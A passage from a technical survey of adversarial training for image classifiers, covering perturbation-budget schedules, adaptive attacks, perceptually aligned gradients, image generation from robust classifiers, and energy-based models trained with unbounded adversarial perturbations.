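| VGG, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Linear rise | 76.44% | 42.26% | 46.34% |
| LeNet, MNIST, 0.4 | Constant | 98.44% | 84.82% | 80.42% |
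| LeNet, MNIST, 0.4 | Linear rise | 98.94% | 86.09% | 82.95% |

The gains are small but consistent, and for the ResNet-18 they are several times the variation between runs. The older VGG network gained mostly in clean accuracy. On MNIST, the Square attack succeeded more often than AutoPGD, which is a sign of gradient masking, so the gain of 2.5 points under Square is the more reliable figure. The schedule also made training on MNIST less sensitive to the learning rate. Gradually raising the learning rate instead did not have the same benefit.

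Liu and colleagues report even higher robustness for a schedule that resets twice and combines the three resulting networks. Most of that gain comes from combining networks, which raised the ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoPGD by seven points even at a constant budget.

Raising the budget during training is the best-supported remedy for large perturbation balls, because it also accounted for most of the clean accuracy that Addepalli and colleagues recovered at 16/255. Brief fine-tuning at the larger budget is simpler, and in their tests it too did better than a similar method trained at 16/255 throughout.

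### Adjusting the attack to each image

Friendly Adversarial Training keeps the radius fixed and stops an attack soon after it changes the network's prediction, so an image near the decision boundary moves only a short way. In Addepalli and colleagues' comparison at 16/255, this preserved clean accuracy better than ordinary PGD training but gave no gain in robustness against strong attacks.

Wang and colleagues stop each attack according to how well it has converged. For an image x₀ that the attack has moved to x, where the gradient is g, they compute

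$$c(x) = \varepsilon\|g\|_1 - (x-x_0)\cdot g$$

The value c is how much more loss a linear forecast predicts from moving to the best point in the ball. It is zero at a local maximum of the loss, so lower values mean a more complete search. In the one-dimensional example with a budget of 8, c is 1.68 at the unaltered image, zero at the peak, and 4.32 after a full FGSM step, which overshoots the peak and is worse by this measure than no step.

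Their method starts with a lenient threshold of 0.5 for c and tightens it to zero over the first 100 of 120 epochs, so early attacks stop after few steps and later ones use all ten. They got the idea from an experiment in which replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs made the final network more robust. This fits with the slow starts that Liu and colleagues observed at large budgets, since both results favour weaker attacks at first.

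On a wide CIFAR-10 network, the method scored 48.70% under 20-step PGD, compared with the 45.8% published by Mądry and colleagues. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses a different loss, the gain shrank from 2.9 points to half a point (47.27% against 46.8%). An earlier method that increases the number of steps during training matched the published network under PGD but fell 4.5 points behind it under Carlini and Wagner's attack. The new method's benefit is doubtful because its gain was so small under the stronger of the two attacks and the study predates AutoAttack.

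Some researchers change the distance itself for each image. Teymourian and colleagues cite work by Ding and colleagues, who argue for setting ε by the image's margin, its distance from the network's decision boundary. ATAS does something similar through the step size, which in a one-step attack largely determines how far the image moves. It uses

$$\alpha = \frac{0.02\,\varepsilon}{0.01+\sqrt{v}}$$

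where v is a running average of the squared length of the image's gradient. The step is 2ε when the gradient is negligible, ε when √v is 0.01, and ε/2 when √v is 0.03.

ATAS has performed poorly under strong attacks. At 8/255, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 37.25%, more than six points below SORA's, though its clean accuracy was seven points higher. At 12/255 and 16/255, its accuracy under PGD averaged around 10% and varied so much between runs that some had probably collapsed. Taking short steps on the most sensitive images seems to have raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

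Margins and gradients also describe only the network. An image can lie close to the decision boundary because it is ambiguous to people or because the network relies on a fragile feature. In the second case, a smaller budget would leave that weakness in place.

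## Images and features from classifiers trained at different budgets

When researchers attack a robust classifier with a budget much larger than its training budget, the perturbed image often resembles another class. They have used this effect to generate images with networks trained only to classify. The results depend on how robust the network is, but more robustness does not always improve them.

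### Perturbations far beyond the training budget

Tsipras and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups photographs into broad animal classes such as dog, bird and fish. They then ran PGD on test images, usually with a far larger budget.

| Dataset | Norm | Training budget | Budget for the images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
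| MNIST | ℓ2 | 1.5 | 4 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 0.125 (about 32/255) | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.314 | 4.7 | 15 |
| Restricted ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 0.005 | 0.25 | 50 |
| Restricted ImageNet | ℓ2 | 1 | 40 | 40 |

An ℓ2 perturbation of 40, spread evenly over an ImageNet input, changes each pixel value by about 26/255. This perturbation is large, but still less than a third of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs.

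The attacks on robust networks added recognisable features of another class, and many of the resulting images could pass for examples of that class. Attacks with the same budgets on standard networks produced images that looked like noisy copies of the original. For the robust networks, blending the original image with the attacked one gave a smooth and plausible series of images between the two classes.

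Even before any attack, the gradient of a robust network's loss with respect to the pixels highlights edges and other features that people would notice, while a standard network's gradient looks like static. Researchers call the robust kind perceptually aligned gradients.

Tsipras and colleagues say that training at the larger budgets would be impossible, because the perturbations can change an image's true class. What the networks learned from small perturbations therefore still worked at up to 50 times the distance. The exception is MNIST under ℓ∞, where the two budgets are the same. Tramèr and colleagues found that a budget of 0.3 can change what people see in some MNIST digits.

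### Generating pictures with a classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues used the effect to generate images in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019). They fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the images of one class, drew a blurry starting image from it, and changed that image by gradient steps to lower the classifier's loss for the class. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was a ResNet-50 trained at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, with seven attack steps of size 0.1.

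The generated pictures had an Inception Score of 7.5. This score is high when a separate image classifier labels each picture confidently and the labels vary across the set. It involves no comparison with real images.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Contrastive Energy-Based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability*, used essentially the same method on the same trained network and got an Inception Score of 9.26. Sampling details can therefore shift the score by almost two points, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare. Their FID was 56.72, while a 2020 diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many small steps, had an FID of 3.17 and a similar Inception Score of 9.46. Wang and colleagues saw realistic overall shapes in the classifier's images, with artefacts in the fine detail that might explain the poor FID. A method that pushes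 images towards a confident class label would also naturally do better on the Inception Score.

Much of the quality also comes from the starting image. In *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024) generated images from different starting points with one robust classifier. Starting from pure noise gave an Inception Score of 1.82 and an FID of 357. Starting from a normal distribution fitted to each class raised the Inception Score to 7.18 and lowered the FID to 65. The classifier seems good at adding class features to a rough layout of shapes and colours but poor at producing the layout.

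### Similar pictures without adversarial training

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested whether the effect needs adversarial training at all. They used randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its predictions over many noisy copies of the input:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+u)\big]$$

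The network f trains on images with random Gaussian noise, and no attack is involved. The averaging provides a guarantee. If p₁ and p₂ are the two highest averaged class probabilities, the prediction can't change within an ℓ2 radius of

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big)$$

For example, σ = 0.5 with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 guarantees a radius of about 0.73.

Kaur and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet network with an ℓ2 budget of 40, using 300 steps of size 0.7. The images took on features of the target class, as they did with an adversarially trained network but not with a standard one. The smoothed network could also generate pictures from random starting images, but the results often lacked overall coherence. For example, one picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes.

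Smoothing produces similar images with no min-max contest in training, and adding adversarial training to the smoothed network made no large difference to them. This is evidence against a proposal by Tsipras and colleagues that such a contest might be the common cause of the images from adversarially trained classifiers and from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to detect them. Kaur and colleagues judged the images by eye and gave no quality scores, so they could have missed moderate differences.

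Their experiment doesn't show whether robustness is the cause, because smoothed networks are also robust. They normally averaged the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each generation step, which could also have cleaned it up. With a single copy, the pictures were only slightly less developed. For example, a terrier had fewer ears.

In *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021) trained ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers on noisy images and generated pictures from them without averaging the predictions. Training noise of strength 8/255 gave pictures that were hard to recognise, 16/255 gave a visible ship, and 24/255 gave recognisable cars, birds and ships. Clean accuracy was almost the same at all three strengths, so it did not indicate how well a network would generate pictures.

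If those strengths are standard deviations, the strongest noise has a typical ℓ2 length of about 5.2 on CIFAR-10, ten times the usual attack budget. Zhu and colleagues expected that noise would need to be larger than an attack, because a random perturbation is much less likely to produce an image that the network handles badly.

### Two energies and the classification loss

Several explanations of these pictures use the energy score that Grathwohl and colleagues read off a classifier. That score, minus the log-sum-exp of the logits, is the marginal energy E(x). Each class also has a joint energy, E(x, y) = −f(x)[y], which is low when the network treats x as a likely example of class y. The cross-entropy loss is the difference between the two:

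$$L(x,y) = E(x,y) - E(x)$$

Suppose an image of the first class has logits 3 and 1. Its joint energy is −3 and its marginal energy is −3.13, so the loss is 0.13. An attack that changes the logits to 2 and 4 raises the joint energy to −2, lowers the marginal energy to −4.13, and increases the loss to 2.13. The network now scores the image as a worse example of its class but as more likely data overall.

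Mirza and colleagues observed this pattern on a standard CIFAR-10 network. Untargeted PGD attacks sharply lowered the marginal energy. Targeted attacks on the cross-entropy raised it, because lowering the loss for the target class reverses both terms. The Square and Carlini-Wagner attacks, which don't use the cross-entropy, hardly changed the marginal energy.

Generating a picture by lowering the loss for a chosen class is also a targeted attack. It lowers the joint energy of that class, as intended, but also tends to raise the marginal energy, which makes the picture less likely under the network's implicit model of the data.

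The obvious fix is to follow only the joint energy, which gave Zhu and colleagues better-looking pictures. Kaur and colleagues did the same for smoothed networks by raising the target logit instead of lowering the cross-entropy, and they also preferred the results. Wang and colleagues found that dropping the marginal term raised the Inception Score from 9.26 to 9.77, and reversing its sign raised it to 9.80. FID improved only from 56.72 to 55.91, so the marginal term explains at most a small part of the difference between these pictures and real ones.

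### Why training near real images gives useful gradients

Zhu and colleagues base their explanation on the shape of the joint energy around real images. During adversarial training, an attack finds a nearby image with high joint energy, and the weight update lowers the energy there. Repeating this leaves a broad, low region around the data, so gradient steps that lower the energy tend to lead towards realistic images. In a standard classifier, the energy around a real image is steep and the lowest values lie elsewhere, so the same steps lead away from the data.

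They recorded both energies over 50 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Attacks consistently raised the joint energy and updates lowered it, but the updates had no consistent effect on the marginal energy. Their picture of the broad low region is weaker evidence, because it shows a single image perturbed in two random directions. Even in that picture, the lowest point for the adversarially trained network was some distance from the real image.

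Wang and colleagues start from what a generative model would have to learn. Maximum likelihood training raises the model's probability for real image–label pairs and lowers it for pairs that the model itself produces. If the attacked image x̂ stands in for an image produced by the model, and ŷ for a label drawn from the model's prediction on it, the gradient with respect to the weights splits into two parts:

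$$\underbrace{\nabla f(x,y)-\nabla f(\hat x,y)}_{\text{real against attacked image}} \;+\; \underbrace{\nabla f(\hat x,y)-\nabla f(\hat x,\hat y)}_{\text{correct against predicted label}}$$

Here f(x, y) is the logit for class y. The second part, averaged over the predicted labels, is exactly the update that ordinary adversarial training makes. Wang and colleagues therefore describe adversarial training as a biased form of maximum likelihood. Standard training replaces the attacked image with another real one, so it never corrects the network on unrealistic images that the network wrongly scores as likely.

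The derivation is weakest where it substitutes an attacked image for a generated one. An attack with a budget of 0.5 stays close to a real photograph, but a generative model must also handle images far from any photograph. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the ball biases the sampling, but they don't derive the size of the bias or how it changes with ε.

Zhu and colleagues describe training as lowering the energy of attacked images, while Wang and colleagues treat those images as negative examples. These accounts are more compatible than they seem, because the update makes an attacked image more likely with its correct label and less likely with the predicted one. Adversarial training leaves out the comparison between real and attacked images, so nothing in its loss directly controls the marginal energy. This agrees with the measurements of Zhu and colleagues.

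Mirza and colleagues treat the marginal energy as more important. They compared real and attacked images for eight CIFAR-10 classifiers with robust accuracies from 49% to 71%. Attacks changed the marginal energy less in the more robust classifiers. During PGD training, this change stayed small for most of the run, then grew sharply as the error on attacked test images began to rise. So training can smooth the marginal energy around an image even if it doesn't consistently raise or lower that energy.

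A smoother energy does not guarantee better pictures, though. Mirza and colleagues used the same improved sampling method to generate pictures with several robust classifiers. MART is a form of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified images.

| Training method | Norm | Robust accuracy (ℓ∞) | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | ℓ∞ | 49.25% | 7.96 | 72.15 |
| TRADES | ℓ∞ | 53.08% | 7.19 | 72.51 |
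| MART | ℓ∞ | 56.29% | 8.11 | 66.98 |
| TRADES with generated data | ℓ∞ | 70.69% | 7.66 | 97.38 |
| PGD | ℓ2 | – | 8.58 | 45.19 |
| TRADES with generated data | ℓ2 | – | 8.97 | 30.74 |

The most robust ℓ∞ network had the worst FID. Mirza and colleagues also found that the old PGD network needed fewer steps than newer TRADES networks to produce a recognisable object, although it soon oversaturated the colours. They suspect that the KL divergence penalty in TRADES is responsible, because it pulls the energies of real and attacked images together and could leave the generator with only a weak gradient.

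Changing the norm made a bigger difference than changing the training method. Both ℓ2 networks had much lower FIDs than their ℓ∞ counterparts. The size of the ball can't easily explain this, because at the usual CIFAR-10 budgets the ℓ∞ ball extends more than three times as far in Euclidean distance as the ℓ2 ball.

### Changes along and away from the image manifold

The energy accounts explain how robust training can produce a usable gradient, but not how much robustness is best. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) addresses that question with a geometric argument.

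Most arrays of pixel values look like static, and realistic images occupy a small part of the space of possible arrays. In this argument, that part is treated as a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. A small perturbation to an image can point along the surface (on-manifold), which might alter the shape of a frog's leg, or at right angles to it (off-manifold), which would add static.

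Let f be the network's score for one class, u random noise, and u_off the part of u that points off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues measure how much of the network's sensitivity is off-manifold with the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}$$

They prove that, as the noise shrinks to zero, ρ approaches the share of the gradient's squared length that comes from its off-manifold component. A network is therefore insensitive to off-manifold noise if and only if its gradient lies along the manifold.

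This is because very small noise changes the output by the dot product of the gradient and the noise. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the manifold runs horizontally and the gradient is (3, 1). The mean squared change in the output is σ² for vertical noise of variance σ², and 10σ² for noise of that variance in both directions. The ratio is 0.1, which is also the vertical share of the squared gradient, 1/(9 + 1).

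A small step along such a gradient turns one realistic image into another. The theorem does not guarantee this for longer steps, because the manifold may curve away from the gradient's direction.

The best possible classifier, which knows the true class probabilities of every image, has this property. Its gradient is

$$\nabla \log p(y\mid x) = \nabla \log p(x\mid y) - \sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla \log p(x\mid j)$$

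Every term on the right points along the manifold, so their sum does too. Anything unrelated to the label cancels. If cats and dogs appear against the same kinds of background, the background contributes the same amount d to each class's gradient. Its net contribution is d − Σⱼ p(j|x)d = 0 because the probabilities add up to 1, so only the animal contributes to the total.

This is compatible with the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues in which every highly accurate classifier is fragile, including the best possible one, because ρ is a ratio. A classifier can be completely insensitive to off-manifold noise and still be very sensitive to small on-manifold changes. In that distribution the weak features vary freely in every direction, so almost no perturbations are off-manifold.

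Srinivas and colleagues argue that robust training should reduce off-manifold sensitivity first, because a network needs on-manifold sensitivity to tell the classes apart. A penalty on the gradient's length can remove the off-manifold part without making the training images harder to classify, and it hurts accuracy only when it reduces the on-manifold part. Their argument is informal, and they rely on experiments to support it.

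### Weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness

Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 at many levels of robustness, using ℓ2 adversarial training, randomised smoothing and two penalties that discourage sensitivity to the input. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image, in this case from 3,072 pixel values to 128 numbers, and then reconstructs it. They perturbed images along and away from the estimated manifold by the same distance and recorded the change in the classifier's output.

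They also compared each classifier's gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model would change the image to make it more likely. LPIPS, the perceptual distance, measured how similar the two looked. As training put more emphasis on robustness, the networks went through three regimes:

| Regime | Off-manifold sensitivity | On-manifold sensitivity | Accuracy | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
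| Weak | High, slowly falling | Roughly constant | High | Looks like noise |
| Bayes-aligned | Below on-manifold | Roughly constant | Still high | Closest to the diffusion model's |
| Excessive | Low | Falling | Drops steeply | Similarity declines |

The Bayes-aligned regime begins where off-manifold sensitivity drops below on-manifold sensitivity. The excessive regime begins where on-manifold sensitivity starts to fall as well. The training methods produced the regimes in the same order across ten random seeds. Because both boundaries depend on these sensitivities, the theory does not predict a particular ε for either.

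Tsipras and colleagues measured accuracies on CIFAR-10 that give a rough sense of scale, though they used a different network and did not estimate a manifold.

| ℓ2 training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at that budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.20% | – |
| 20/255 (0.08) | 91.77% | 84.70% |
| 80/255 (0.31) | 88.38% | 68.69% |
| 320/255 (1.25) | 75.75% | 39.76% |

The classifier trained at a budget of 0.31 yielded recognisable images of other classes and lost less than four points of clean accuracy, as would be expected in the Bayes-aligned regime. At a budget of 1.25, clean accuracy fell by more than 16 points. This could indicate excessive robustness, but accuracy can fall for other reasons, so confirming this would require testing the gradients of that network.

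Srinivas and colleagues also tested networks that Salman and colleagues had trained on full-size ImageNet photographs at ℓ2 budgets, and found that similarity to the diffusion model's direction rose with robustness. They trained their own networks on ImageNet images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, using budgets large enough that both similarity and accuracy declined.

Randomised smoothing has a related effect on images. Kaur and colleagues tried σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, where a larger σ makes the network more robust but less accurate. At small values, attacks scattered features of the target class over the image, while at large values they tended to produce one coherent object. None of the images were worse at σ = 1.0, even though the network was less accurate, so the best σ for generating images may differ from the best σ for classification.

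### How well the evidence supports the three regimes

In the strongest test of the theory, Srinivas and colleagues used images in which they knew which pixels mattered. They placed the letter A above or below an MNIST digit, so the letter carried no information about the label. They then added noise to either the digit or the letter and measured the effect on the output. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the relative difference was much larger in an adversarially trained network.

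In natural photographs, the background is rarely irrelevant to the label. Water may help to identify a fish, and in a dataset with many classes, almost any part of the picture can carry some information about the label. In that case, even a perfect classifier's gradient would not single out the object.

The similarity measurements on photographs are also indirect. The best possible classifier for CIFAR-10 isn't available, so the diffusion model's direction is used instead. That direction shows how to make an image more likely, which is related to making a class more probable but not the same. The LPIPS scores are uncertain too. Srinivas and colleagues computed them with AlexNet, and Addepalli and colleagues found that LPIPS with AlexNet could not separate class-changing perturbations from noise-like ones, though comparing pictures of gradients is a different task. Still, the decline at high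 robustness is visible in the gradients, and it coincides with a loss of accuracy, which is measured without LPIPS.

Excessive robustness closely resembles the invariance-based errors that Tramèr and colleagues found on MNIST, because in both cases the network no longer responds to changes that should affect its answer. Srinivas and colleagues conclude that training should not aim for more robustness than the best possible classifier has, and they criticise benchmarks for not distinguishing on-manifold from off-manifold robustness. This advice is hard to follow because it requires an estimate of the manifold, and a norm ball contains both on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations.

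### Reusing features from robust classifiers

Training budgets also affect how useful a network's features are for other tasks. Salman and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers at ℓ2 budgets from 0.01 to 5 and adapted them to twelve other image classification datasets. The robust networks often did better than standard ones, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet.

The best budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, but about ten times smaller for most of the other datasets. Salman and colleagues suggested that the difference comes from how fine the relevant details are. Training at a large budget discourages a network from using details that a perturbation of that size could erase, which does more harm when the new task depends on them.

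Image resolution explains much of the difference between CIFAR and the other datasets in how accuracy varies with the training budget. A CIFAR image must be enlarged from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels to fit an ImageNet network, which turns each pixel into a block of 49. The ℓ2 length of any change therefore grows by a factor of √49 = 7, and a budget of 3 on the enlarged image corresponds to about 0.43 on the original. When Salman and colleagues shrank the images of the other datasets to 32 × 32 and enlarged them again, accuracy varied with the training budget in almost the same way as for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

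## Learning an image model from large perturbations of unrelated images

In *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training*, Yin, Li and Rohde (2022) trained a network to tell real photographs of one kind, such as faces, from unrelated photographs that an attack had altered to raise the network's score. Adversarial training of a classifier compares the possible labels for an attacked image, not attacked images with real ones. In their method, the attack could change a photograph by any amount, and after training it could turn an unrelated photograph into a fairly realistic face.

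### One round of training

The network gives each image x a single number f(x), and a logistic function σ turns that number into a score D(x) between 0 and 1. Training raises D on real images and lowers it on attacked outside images:

$$\max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log D(x)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_0}\Big[\min_{x'} \log\big(1-D(x')\big)\Big]$$

Here p_data is the distribution of real images, p₀ is the distribution of outside images, and x′ is the attacked version of x. The energy is −f(x), so the attack searches for images with low energy. An earlier method for detecting adversarial examples had the same objective but kept x′ inside a small ℓ2 ball around x, whereas Yin, Li and Rohde let x′ be any image.

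For CIFAR-10, a round of training has three steps:

1. Draw a batch of CIFAR-10 images and a batch from 80 Million Tiny Images, a much larger and more varied collection.
2. Move each outside image up to 25 gradient steps of size 0.1 in the direction that raises f, with no projection.
3. Update the weights once, to raise D on the real batch and lower it on the attacked batch.

To reduce overfitting, Yin, Li and Rohde also apply a short attack of five steps to the real images, and randomly crop and flip them. These images keep the label "real", just as an attacked image of a frog keeps the label "frog" in classifier training.

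### The best possible D

Suppose the attack is perfect, and let α be the highest value that D takes anywhere. The attack then moves every outside image to a point where D equals α, so the second term of the objective is log(1 − α). D is at most α on real images, so the first term is at most log α. The total can't exceed

$$\log\alpha + \log(1-\alpha) = \log\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)\big] \le \log\tfrac14 = -\log 4$$

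with equality on the right only at α = 1/2. To reach −log 4, D must equal 1/2 on the whole support of the data, meaning every image that the data distribution can produce. Outside the support, D can take any value up to 1/2.

This optimum contains no information about how common each kind of image is. Suppose 90% of the real images show cats and 10% show dogs. If D reflected this by scoring cats at 0.6 and dogs at 0.4, the attack would turn every outside image into a cat. The objective would then be 0.9 log 0.6 + 0.1 log 0.4 + log 0.4 ≈ −1.47, which is worse than the optimum's −log 4 ≈ −1.39. Whenever D varies within the support, the attack can move outside images to where D is highest, so the best D is constant there.

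The theorem guarantees only that no outside image scores higher than a real one. Its bound of "at most 1/2" includes 1/2 itself, so a network that scores every possible image at 1/2 also reaches −log 4, even though it doesn't separate faces from static. Any separation has to come from training. If D were the same everywhere, the attack would have no gradient to follow, so the outside images would stay where they were, and the next update would lower D around them.

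In a two-dimensional test with data clustered around the origin, the trained D sloped up towards the data from every direction, but its plotted values ranged only from about 0.497 to 0.498. The attack can still follow this gentle slope because its steps are normalised, so their length doesn't depend on how steep D is.

The proof also assumes an attack that finds the highest point of D from any start, a network that can represent any function, and unlimited data, none of which holds in practice. Gradient ascent may stop at the nearest peak. With only 50,000 training images, a sufficiently flexible network could give high scores to those exact images and nothing else. Yin, Li and Rohde checked for this memorisation by finding the training images closest to their generated ones, and saw no resemblance.

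### Why distance helps

Suppose the data are numbers between 0 and 1, and every outside example starts at 5. Early in training, D has a false peak at 2 and slopes down from there to 5 and beyond.

An attack with a budget of 1 climbs left from 5 and stops at 4. It can only test D between 4 and 6, so training lowers D in that range and never corrects the peak at 2. Anyone who later generates data by climbing further from 5 could end up at 2, which is not a possible data point.

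With 40 steps of 0.1 and no ball, the attack reaches 2 after 30 steps and spends the other 10 moving back and forth across the peak there. The training update then lowers D at the peak. After enough rounds the peak is gone, and later attacks continue to the edge of the data at 1, which is 4 units from the start. A ball of radius 4 would work equally well in this example, because the benefit comes from how far the attack can move. Removing the projection is just a simple way to allow that distance.

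Even with a long path, the outside examples may need to start on more than one side of the data. An attack from 5 would stop when it reached the data, so a false peak at −2 would survive unless some examples started on the other side. The two-dimensional test gave the same result. False peaks disappeared when the outside points started all over the square, but some remained when the points all started in one corner. On CIFAR-10, using 80 Million Tiny Images as the outside examples gave better FID than using CIFAR-100 or a single class of it.

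### When an attacked image becomes realistic

The "not data" label becomes wrong only if an attack produces something that could have come from the dataset. In the one-dimensional example, an attacked point that arrives at 0.8 is identical to a real point at 0.8, so training receives both labels for the same input. If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of real and attacked points, the best score for that mixture is

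$$D(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

Where real points are three times as common as attacked ones, D rises to 0.75. The high score attracts more attacked points, which lower it again. When real and attacked points are equally common, D is 1/2, the two labels cancel, and the score stops changing. The wrong labels therefore lead to the flat optimum, but D loses the information about frequency. In a classifier, wrong labels train the network to classify a deer-like image as a frog, and the same image may have no opposing label.

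### How far the attacks moved the images

For all four image generators, only the number and size of the steps limited the training attack. The table gives Yin, Li and Rohde's settings and path lengths calculated from them.

| Dataset | Steps in training | Step size | Longest training path | Path when generating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 0 to 25 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 32 × 0.2 = 6.4 |
| CelebA-HQ faces, 256 × 256 | 0 to 40 | 2.0 | 80 | 20 × 8 = 160 |
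| AFHQ cats, 256 × 256 | 0 to 25 | 2.0 | 50 | 14 × 8 = 112 |
| LSUN churches, 256 × 256 | 0 to 35 | 2.0 | 70 | 17 × 8 = 136 |

The CIFAR-10 attack moved images only a short distance. Its longest path was 2.5, five times the usual classifier budget of 0.5, and a change of that size spread evenly over the image would alter each pixel value by about 11/255. For the faces, the same calculation gives about 46/255, assuming pixel values from 0 to 1. The one-dimensional account, in which attacks cross the whole gap to the data, therefore fits the larger images better than CIFAR-10. Generation also used paths about 2 to 2.5 times as long as the longest in training.

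Training started with zero steps, when the model only had to tell real images from unaltered outside ones, and then added one step at a time. CIFAR-10 and the faces got five epochs at each number of steps, while the cats, with only about 5,000 training images, got 50. On CIFAR-10, this schedule reached a good FID sooner than training with 25 steps throughout, because the early rounds needed less computation. The schedule resembles the rising budget that Liu and colleagues recommend for classifiers, but its main purpose was to save time.

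Among CIFAR-10 runs with a fixed number of steps, 25 steps gave better images than 15, and 15 better than 5. All three runs used the same step size, so more steps also meant a longer path, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. Another test, for generation only, fixed the path length at 6.4 and varied the number of steps. FID was 13.07 for 64 steps, 13.21 for 32 and 13.49 for 16, so distance seems to matter much more than the number of steps. Attacks that continued well past the best distance produced oversaturated colours.

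Path length is only an upper limit on how far the attack moves an image. Training on the faces at first failed because the network learned to separate the two batches with 100% accuracy within a few hundred updates, while the attacked images had moved only a small fraction of the path length and showed no features of a face. Yin, Li and Rohde believe the network had learned a few low-level cues that distinguished the two sets but gave the attack no useful direction.

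They fixed this with an R1 penalty, which comes from work on generative adversarial networks and penalises steep gradients of the network's output at real images. Its weight was 30 for faces and 100 for cats and churches, but only 0.01 for CIFAR-10. They report no other instability.

### Quality of the generated images

To generate an image, Yin, Li and Rohde started with an unrelated photograph and perturbed it to raise f. The table compares their FID with that of VAEBM, an energy-based model that relies on a second network, and with the best FID they list for any other type of generator (last column).

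| Dataset | Yin, Li and Rohde | VAEBM | Best other generator listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13.21 | 12.19 | 2.20 (score-based diffusion) |
| CelebA-HQ, 256 × 256 | 17.31 | 20.38 | 8.03 (ProgressiveGAN) |
| AFHQ cats, 256 × 256 | 13.35 | – | 5.13 (StyleGAN2, at 512 × 512) |
| LSUN churches, 64 × 64 | 10.84 | 13.51 | – |
| LSUN churches, 256 × 256 | 14.87 | – | 6.42 (ProgressiveGAN) |

In 2022, the method was competitive with energy-based models but clearly behind the best generators. Its images were far better than those from ordinary robust classifiers. Small differences in the table mean little, because Yin, Li and Rohde chose the training checkpoint with the best FID, and because their step-size test gave 18.97 for faces at settings matching those that produced 17.31.

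The choice of starting photograph still affected the result. Blurring the photograph beforehand removed some artefacts from the faces but made FID slightly worse. Diffusion models have since improved further on CIFAR-10. Yin and colleagues list an FID of 1.79 for EDM, a 2022 model.

### Detecting outside images

A network that scores real images above outside ones can also be used as a detector. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a random real image scores higher than a random outside image, so 100% is perfect and 50% is chance. In the worst-case test, an attack first alters the outside images to raise their scores. The table gives the ordinary AUC, then the worst-case AUC, for detectors of CIFAR-10 images. RATIO is a 2020 classifier trained on attacked images from both inside and outside the dataset, and JEM is the energy-based classifier of Grathwohl and colleagues.

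| Outside images | Yin, Li and Rohde | RATIO | JEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 93.0% / 81.6% | 96.5% / 81.3% | 89.3% / 7.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.3% / 70.3% | 91.6% / 73.0% | 87.6% / 19.2% |
| ImageNet | 89.7% / 71.2% | 91.3% / 73.5% | 86.7% / 21.2% |

The method came close to RATIO without using class labels, but it did so with a separate detector, not the network that generated the CIFAR-10 images. Yin, Li and Rohde trained this detector with perturbations limited to small ℓ2 balls, with a radius of 0.5 for outside images and 0.25 for real ones, so its results are no evidence for unconstrained perturbations.

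The three networks for larger images are a better test. Under attacks with an ℓ2 radius of 7, the face network's AUC against ImageNet photographs stayed above 99%. The lowest AUC under attack for any of the three was 87%, for the church network against CIFAR-10 images.

At a radius of 100, every AUC fell below 14%, and most fell below 10%. Yin, Li and Rohde reasonably take the collapse as a sign that the gradients were not masked. It also shows that the networks were far from the theoretical optimum, where no image scores above 1/2. An attacked image could then at best tie with a real one, and the AUC could not drop below 50%. These networks scored most attacked images higher than real photographs. A radius of 100 is longer than any path in their training, so the attack probably reached false peaks in the networks' scores that training had never reached.

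### Comparison with Langevin sampling

Energy-based models more often train by maximum likelihood, which contrasts real images with images sampled from the model itself. The usual sampler is Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise z to each gradient step:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \frac{\lambda}{2}\nabla f(x_t) + \sqrt{\lambda}\,z_t, \qquad z_t\sim N(0,I)$$

With enough sufficiently small steps, Langevin sampling produces images in proportion to the model's density. Training reaches equilibrium when the samples match the data in both appearance and frequency. In principle, a Langevin-trained model therefore learns the whole density, while a PGD-trained model learns at most its support.

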